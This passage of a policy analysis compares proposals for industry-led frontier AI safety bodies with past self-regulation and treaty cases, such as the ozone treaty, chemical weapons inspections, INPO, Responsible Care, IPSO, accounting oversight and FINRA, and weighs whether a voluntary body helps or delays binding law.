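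DuPont had identified possible replacements for CFCs in the 1970s but largely stopped work on them around 1980, because they would cost several times as much and nobody would buy them without regulation. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont expected to gain from a ban because it could sell new, more profitable chemicals. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of its revenue. This explains why DuPont could accept a treaty, but not why it changed its position when it did, since it had known about the replacements while it was still fighting regulation.

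In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The report alarmed the public, but the measurements that proved CFCs were responsible came out just after the Montreal Protocol was signed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators left the Antarctic hole out of their discussions. They relied on model projections that ozone would decline if CFC production kept growing, and DuPont cited new projections of this kind as its reason for changing position.

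An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to regulate CFCs, and a settlement gave the agency until November 1987 to decide whether to regulate them. American producers therefore might face rules that would not apply to their European competitors, whereas a treaty would bind both.

In the talks that led to the Montreal Protocol, American negotiators began by asking for CFC cuts of up to 95%, although some of President Reagan's officials objected. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for strong action. European governments wanted only a cap on production, partly to protect their own manufacturers, and some Europeans suspected that DuPont already had substitutes. The final treaty banned trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 richer countries agreed to a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change,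 and China and India joined soon afterwards.

The new projections and the threat of American rules probably did most to change DuPont's position, since both were recent in 1986. That change weakened the argument that a treaty would ruin American industry, but diplomats did more to bring about the cuts. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

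### The chemical industry and its inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production and possession of chemical weapons. Inspectors have to visit commercial plants because many ingredients also have peaceful uses, and a ban that covered only military sites would be easy to evade. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented most large American producers, advised the negotiators from the 1980s onwards instead of fighting these inspections. Its members also took part in trial inspections to find out what inspectors would need to see.

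The companies had little to lose from the ban itself, as they were not selling nerve gas. Their worry was about trade secrets and disruption, and the terms dealt with both. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules:

| Group | Examples | Routine inspection of plants above set quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few peaceful uses | Sarin, mustard gas | Strict limits on production, with regular inspection |
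| Schedule 2: some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 48 hours' notice, up to 96 hours on site |
| Schedule 3: large commercial uses | Phosgene, used in plastics | 120 hours' notice, up to 24 hours on site |

A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on its territory:

1. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours of the request.
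2. The country must let the inspectors inside the site within 108 hours of their arrival. Meanwhile they can watch the exits.
3. Under "managed access", the country can cover equipment, log off computers and remove unrelated papers, provided it makes a reasonable effort to settle the suspicion some other way.
4. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

No member had used this power in the convention's first quarter-century, so nobody knows how well it would work against a determined cheat.

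The trade penalties gave American companies a further reason to want ratification. Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members needed extra paperwork as soon as the convention took effect, and three years later members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The association estimated that staying out could cost American producers up to $600 million a year in sales. That was only about 1% of the industry's exports, so money alone doesn't explain its enthusiasm. Companies also wanted to distance themselves from poison gas, especially after Iraq had built its arsenal partly with Western supplies.

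US ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention was still difficult. President George H. W. Bush signed the convention in January 1993, but Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, opposed it. Critics said that hostile countries would cheat or never join. President Clinton's administration withdrew the treaty from a planned vote in 1996 because it lacked support. On 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect worldwide, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it.

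The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 67 votes in the Senate, so it would have failed if eight of the Republicans who supported it had voted no. Industry support made it harder to argue that inspections would burden business, and that could easily have mattered to eight senators. But Clinton had also bargained with Helms and accepted 28 conditions, and Bob Dole, the former Republican leader, had dropped his opposition the day before the vote, so nobody can say which of these won the deciding votes.

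The Senate also struck a condition that would have barred inspectors from countries that support terrorism. But the law that implemented the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. The United States thus accepted foreign inspectors but kept the power to stop them, and other countries could do the same.

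### What AI has in common with these cases

| | Ozone | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies would give up | A product with about 2% of DuPont's revenue | Almost nothing they sold | Time and secrecy for testing; their main product's growth for a capability limit |
| Substitute | Expensive, but within reach | Not needed | None for a more capable model |
| Evidence | Strong projections, with the cause of the hole unproved | Undisputed | Real incidents, with no agreed measure of danger |
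| US government | Led the negotiations | Wanted a treaty under three presidents | Opposes global regulation |
| Cost of staying out | Loss of trade in CFCs | Loss of some trade in chemicals | None yet |

A lot depends on which AI rule the companies are asking for. Testing before release resembles the chemical inspections, because a developer loses some weeks and some privacy but can still sell the product. A common limit on capability is more like the limit on CFCs, but without the replacement that made that limit tolerable. DuPont also had other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn nearly all their money from AI models. They would find it much harder to keep supporting a rule that stopped those models from improving.

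AI has some advantages, since few companies can build frontier models and the huge data centres they use are difficult to hide. Developers also face different rules in Brussels and California, much as DuPont faced the prospect of American rules that spared its European competitors. That gives them a reason to prefer one international standard, provided it isn't much stricter than the rules they face now.

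Inspection is the harder part, because there is no test that identifies a dangerous model the way a chemical test identifies sarin in a sample. Managed access might at least protect a developer's secrets, since an inspector could test a model on the developer's own machines without copying its weights. But the developer would have to prove that the model being inspected was the same one it used elsewhere.

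The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging comparison because it has no inspectors. When negotiators drafted an inspection system, American drug companies feared for their trade secrets, and in 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, saying it would put confidential business information at risk without catching cheats. Biology laboratories, like AI laboratories, can do harmless and dangerous work with the same equipment. The chemical companies were unusual in their willingness to admit inspectors, which depended on years of working out what the inspectors could see. The three AI laboratories have asked for verification, but they haven't published anything comparable to the trial inspections of chemical plants.

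The trade penalties may be the hardest part to copy. Both treaties made staying out costly, and American membership raised that cost for everyone else. The United States could do something similar for AI, because American companies design most of the chips that frontier developers use. The 21 countries have less leverage. The Netherlands makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, and the EU can close its large market, but using either against the United States would invite retaliation that few of those governments could withstand.

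If Washington keeps its present position, the companies' best chance is probably a narrow agreement like the one Amodei suggested to the Security Council. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would not reduce developers' sales, and most governments have already renounced the weapons themselves. Governments could sign it without letting inspectors into data centres, but they would then have only each other's word that it was working.

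## Do industry-run bodies restrain their members?

An industry can set up its own safety body without waiting for Congress or a treaty. Such bodies have restrained their members best when a government regulator could punish anyone who ignored them. Without that threat, companies have often joined, signed the code and carried on much as before.

Industry-run bodies have difficulty restraining their members partly because companies in an industry share a reputation. The business scholar Michael Lenox pointed out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) that when an industry fails to regulate itself, the whole industry often suffers. Each company therefore benefits from its rivals' caution even if it takes no care itself, and a careless company may join a safety scheme to look careful.

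### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Kemeny Commission, appointed by the president, recommended changes to both the federal regulator and the companies. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* includes management involvement and learning from experience among its main themes. The utilities feared that another accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry, and by December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which every American operator joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after this fear and judged the institute a surprising success.

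INPO puts pressure on a badly run plant in several stages:

1. **Inspection.** Roughly every two years, INPO staff and experienced people from other operators spend about two weeks watching how the plant works.
2. **Rating.** INPO gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5.
3. **Peer pressure.** At a private annual meeting, chief executives learn how one another's plants performed.
4. **Insurance.** The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.
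5. **The federal regulator.** INPO can pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a reactor.

The last stage matters even though INPO rarely uses it. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO complained for years about poor management and got little response. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment, and its top executives left.

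Safety improved after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from INPO. Neither organisation prevented a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel.

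AI companies would struggle to copy two of INPO's advantages. Most utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they could share what they learned without losing customers to each other. INPO also keeps its reports confidential, which encourages plant staff to be frank. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold INPO reports it had received voluntarily. The public therefore has to rely on the NRC, but confidentiality is easier to accept when a public agency inspects the same plants.

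### What Responsible Care did to pollution

The American chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt the programme, which had over 100 management practices but set no targets for emissions. Members assessed their own progress, and one board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

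King and Lenox used the pollution reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and compared the 130 to 160 companies in Responsible Care with the rest of the industry. To add up different chemicals, they gave each one a weight w and calculated a plant's emissions as

E = Σ w × (pounds emitted).

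King and Lenox weighted each chemical by one divided by the size of spill that a company must report. Companies must report a spill of one pound of arsenic or 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, so those two amounts counted equally. King and Lenox then subtracted the emissions expected from a plant of the same size making similar products. A positive result meant that a plant was dirtier than its peers.

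Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and membership did not make them improve faster. In King and Lenox's main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, but few companies joined or left during the study, so this test had limited power to detect an effect. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement.

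The industry's total weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the decade. Only the comparison with non-members shows why that fall doesn't prove self-regulation worked. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credited the fall mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. Terry Yosie, who defended the programme for the industry, replied that it had since replaced its old codes and added a security programme with outside verification.

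Later research on pollution was less favourable. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants and adjusted for the kind of company that chooses to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But data for 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 suggest that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the method. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A voluntary AI body might likewise do more to prevent failures that embarrass a laboratory than to reduce risks that fall mainly on outsiders.

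#### Adding outside certification

Responsible Care required its members to be certified by outside auditors from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

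King was more optimistic in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* He welcomed the industry's new system for checking and disciplining members, and cited research showing that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. Both findings can be right if certification improved how companies manage pollution without making them cut it faster than their competitors did.

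The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness because its auditors will check whether a company's controls work as the company intended. The Responsible Care results suggest such audits may improve paperwork and procedures more than safety.

### British newspapers refuse a recognised regulator

British newspapers had a self-regulator, the Press Complaints Commission, when journalists at the *News of the World* were hacking into people's voicemail. The Commission could not fine anyone, and in 2009 it found no evidence that the hacking was continuing. It also could not make publishers stay, and the Express group left in January 2011.

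Lord Justice Leveson's public inquiry recommended in November 2012 that the British press should still regulate itself, but through an independent body that met legal standards. The government set up a panel under a royal charter to decide which regulators qualified. Most national newspapers objected that the charter gave politicians a way to interfere. In 2014 they formed the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which has never sought the panel's recognition. The panel has recognised only one regulator, Impress, which mostly covers small publishers.

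In 2013, Parliament legislated to penalise newspapers that stayed outside a recognised regulator. They could have to pay both sides' legal costs in a libel or privacy case, even if they won. Ministers never brought the costs rule into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. IPSO can fine a newspaper up to £1 million, but it fined none in its first ten years.

Official recognition achieved little once the press industry refused to seek it and the government declined to punish the refusal. Ministers had good reason to hesitate, because a free press has to be able to criticise them. That objection applies much less to testing whether an AI model can help build a weapon. But AI companies could likewise stay out of an officially approved standards body if they gained nothing by joining and faced no penalty for refusing.

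### American accountants lose their self-regulator

Before 2002, the large American accounting firms inspected one another. The law required publicly traded companies to have their accounts audited by an outside firm, but the profession mostly policed the auditors itself. The Public Oversight Board oversaw the profession but depended on it for money. In 2000, when the board planned a special review of whether auditors were independent of their clients, the profession's main association refused to pay for it.

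None of the largest accounting firms ever failed one of these peer reviews. The energy trader Enron collapsed in December 2001, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. Weeks later, its rival Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review. The telecommunications company WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed a huge accounting fraud in June 2002. Congress then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate.

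The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body under the SEC. Only two of its five members may be accountants by profession. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on companies with publicly traded shares, so the audit firms can't cut its budget by refusing to contribute. It inspects the largest firms every year and can fine them or ban them from auditing public companies.

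Inspectors with no stake in the profession found far more to criticise. In 2023 the board's staff found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in about 46% of the audits they examined. The staff choose many of those audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates the problem across the profession. The evidence that inspections have an effect is better than for most regulators, because some foreign governments refused to let the board's inspectors in, which makes it possible to compare auditors with and without inspection. In 2016 the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors who were open to inspection reported more problems at their clients than those who weren't.

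Even a statutory board can become too close to the firms it inspects. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. Former board staff whom KPMG had hired helped it get the lists, as did one employee who still worked at the board. AI laboratories would have a similar reason to try to obtain an evaluator's secret tests.

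### How strict has FINRA been?

FINRA, the regulator that Demis Hassabis wants to copy for AI, has far more power than INPO or IPSO, but critics say it uses that power too leniently. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting the brokerage firms that fund it ahead of small investors. Whistleblowers have accused it of going easy on bad brokers at major financial firms. Brad Bennett, who once ran its enforcement department, thinks some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance.

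A fine discourages a company from breaking a rule only if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the fine, exceeds what the company saves. If a brokerage saves $10 million by neglecting compliance and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $40 million to deter it. FINRA's fines totaled $54.5 million in 2022. It can impose large fines, such as $57 million on the trading app Robinhood in 2021, but that was about 6% of the company's revenue for the previous year.

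Critics also point to a rule that lets FINRA label high-risk firms as "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firms in the rule's first year, although at least 13 qualified by SLCG's analysis of public records. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it isn't a neutral observer. The rule also gives a firm one chance to avoid the label by reducing its staff, and some firms may have done so. The figure is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that FINRA ignored 13 dangerous firms.

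*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, is the broadest study of brokers' conduct. It found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who misbehaved lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found work in the industry again within a year. FINRA therefore leaves many offenders in business, though it also publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which made this study possible and which any customer can look up.

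FINRA's best defence is that it inspects more often than the government does on its own. In 2011 the SEC examined about 8% of the investment advisers it supervised directly, while FINRA and the SEC together examined more than half of all brokerage firms. FINRA can also end a broker's career by barring them from the industry, which is a heavier penalty than a fine. A public agency with too few inspectors might well have protected investors less.

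| Body | Heaviest penalty | Government threat behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Report to the federal regulator | The NRC can shut a reactor | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, though federal rules also tightened |
| Responsible Care | Expulsion, unused up to the 2000 study | General pollution law | No faster fall in emissions; possibly fewer accidents |
| IPSO | Fine of up to £1 million | A costs rule that never took effect | No fines in ten years |
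| Accountants' peer review | Loss of membership | SEC oversight, rarely felt | No large firm failed a review before Enron |
| Accounting oversight board | Ban from auditing public companies | Its own statutory power | Many faults found; better audits abroad where it can inspect |
| FINRA | Exclusion from the business | The SEC can overrule it and act itself | Frequent inspections, but many repeat offenders |

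### What outsiders can see inside the AI laboratories

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the oldest joint body in frontier AI, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on safety practices and helped set up a research fund of more than $10 million. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This resembles how nuclear operators learn from each other's mistakes through INPO, but the Forum does not inspect, rate or punish its members.

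Individual laboratories have gone further by letting outsiders work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

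In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators may well learn more about unreleased models than an official who sees only the finished product, and that advantage didn't require a statute. But unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners, a laboratory can end or narrow an agreement it no longer likes. The evaluators also can't stop a release. Their main power is to publish, so a redaction or delay matters more than it would for an agency that could act on a secret finding.

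The accounting board has a useful compromise on publication. It publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, but keeps its criticism of a firm's internal controls private for a year and releases it only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then. An AI body could handle flaws that an attacker might exploit as the board handles criticism of internal controls. The laboratory would have time to fix them, and would know that the body would eventually publish them if it didn't.

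Evaluators also depend on the laboratories that pay them. Nguyen and colleagues compare this arrangement to banks paying credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments. They suggest tying several years of funding to guaranteed access, including access to unreleased models, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. A contract could do this without a statute, but it would not bind a company that refused to sign, and it would eventually expire, unlike the accounting fee.

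The auditors themselves have asked for rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argued that good auditors also need protection from cheaper rivals who do careless work. Both work for firms that would gain from demand for accredited audits, but they describe a familiar problem: a company that can choose its auditor freely has some reason to choose a lenient one.

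On 3 December, the heads of the White House's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for the accord's four goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies would hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that control standards and board reviews had January deadlines. These dates make the accord more definite than it was in September. But the deadline for hiring auditors comes before the deadline for the standards they will presumably check, and a company that misses a deadline still faces no legal penalty.

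SAFA's largest gap is sanctions. It would set standards for testing and incident reporting, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The companies' own safety rules don't fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these rules had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. Even California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for a company earning $500 million a year.

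Insurers and courts might supply some of the missing pressure. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If such claims succeeded, insurers would have reason to charge less to insure a model that had passed an independent test, much as the nuclear insurer rewards good INPO ratings. But courts act only after damage is done, and no insurer could cover the worst outcomes the laboratories describe.

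### Would common standards favour the largest companies?

Developers of open models have reason to worry about a testing body designed by three companies that mainly sell closed ones. Much of the cost of a test doesn't depend on the developer's size. If testing a model costs $5 million, a company with $1 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of its revenue on the test, while one with $10 million spends half.

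Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies in the years around the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. The new rules therefore reduced the number of small firms competing with the large ones. But the firms that stopped had done lower-quality work than those that continued, so investors may have benefited. A loss of small competitors doesn't by itself show that a standard is unfair.

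The body's design would make a big difference. Hassabis wants representatives of the open-model community on the board, which would give them a voice but not necessarily many votes. The shared testing tools that Nguyen and colleagues propose should lower the cost for small developers, and limiting compulsory tests to frontier models would exempt most of them. A small company that built a very capable open model would still face the tests, but its size would not make a dangerous model any safer.

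### A first step, or a way to delay the law?

The case for starting with a voluntary body is strongest while Congress is unlikely to act. Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted industry practices to develop alongside government oversight, partly to avoid a "race to the bottom". Industry standards can also change faster than statutes. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technology had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House task force's ideas for AI legislation.

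A later regulator can also reuse what a voluntary body has built. In 2003 the new accounting board adopted the profession's existing auditing standards as temporary rules. The federal electricity regulator did much the same with the grid operators' voluntary standards. A voluntary AI body could be useful in this way even if it never disciplined anyone.

Critics fear that the voluntary body will take the place of a law. In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups accepted that voluntary transparency was progress, but said it would "continue to fall short" without binding standards. Self-regulation can persist for years after it has been judged a failure, as it did with British newspapers. In 1990 an official committee gave them 18 months to prove that self-regulation could work. Its chairman, David Calcutt, reported in 1993 that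 self-regulation had not worked and recommended a statutory tribunal. The government declined, and the same self-regulator was still in place when the phone-hacking scandal broke in 2011.

Whether a voluntary body is worth the risk depends on how much it achieves and how long it holds up the law. Suppose a law would arrive in T years and prevent a share s of the harm from AI. A voluntary body starts now and prevents a smaller share r, but delays the law by d years. If the yearly harm would otherwise stay constant, the body does more good than damage when

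rT > (s − r)d.

The left side is the harm the body prevents before the law would have arrived, and the right side is the protection lost during the delay. If the body prevents 20% of the harm and a law four years away would prevent 60%, the body is worth having as long as it delays the law by less than two years. If the body prevents nothing, as Responsible Care apparently did for pollution, any delay is a loss. AI risks will probably grow as models improve, which makes later years matter more and shortens the delay worth accepting.

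With President Trump opposed to binding rules until at least January 2029, a voluntary body started now probably can't delay a federal law by much in the next two years. After that, a president might be willing to sign one, and the companies could point to their existing body as a reason to wait. Bengio's request for a roadmap from voluntary to mandatory testing addresses this risk, but a deadline may not be enough, since the British press ignored one without consequences. The three laboratories could make their roadmap more credible by publishing the text of the law they want and committing now to support it on a fixed date, whether or not their own body seems to be working.
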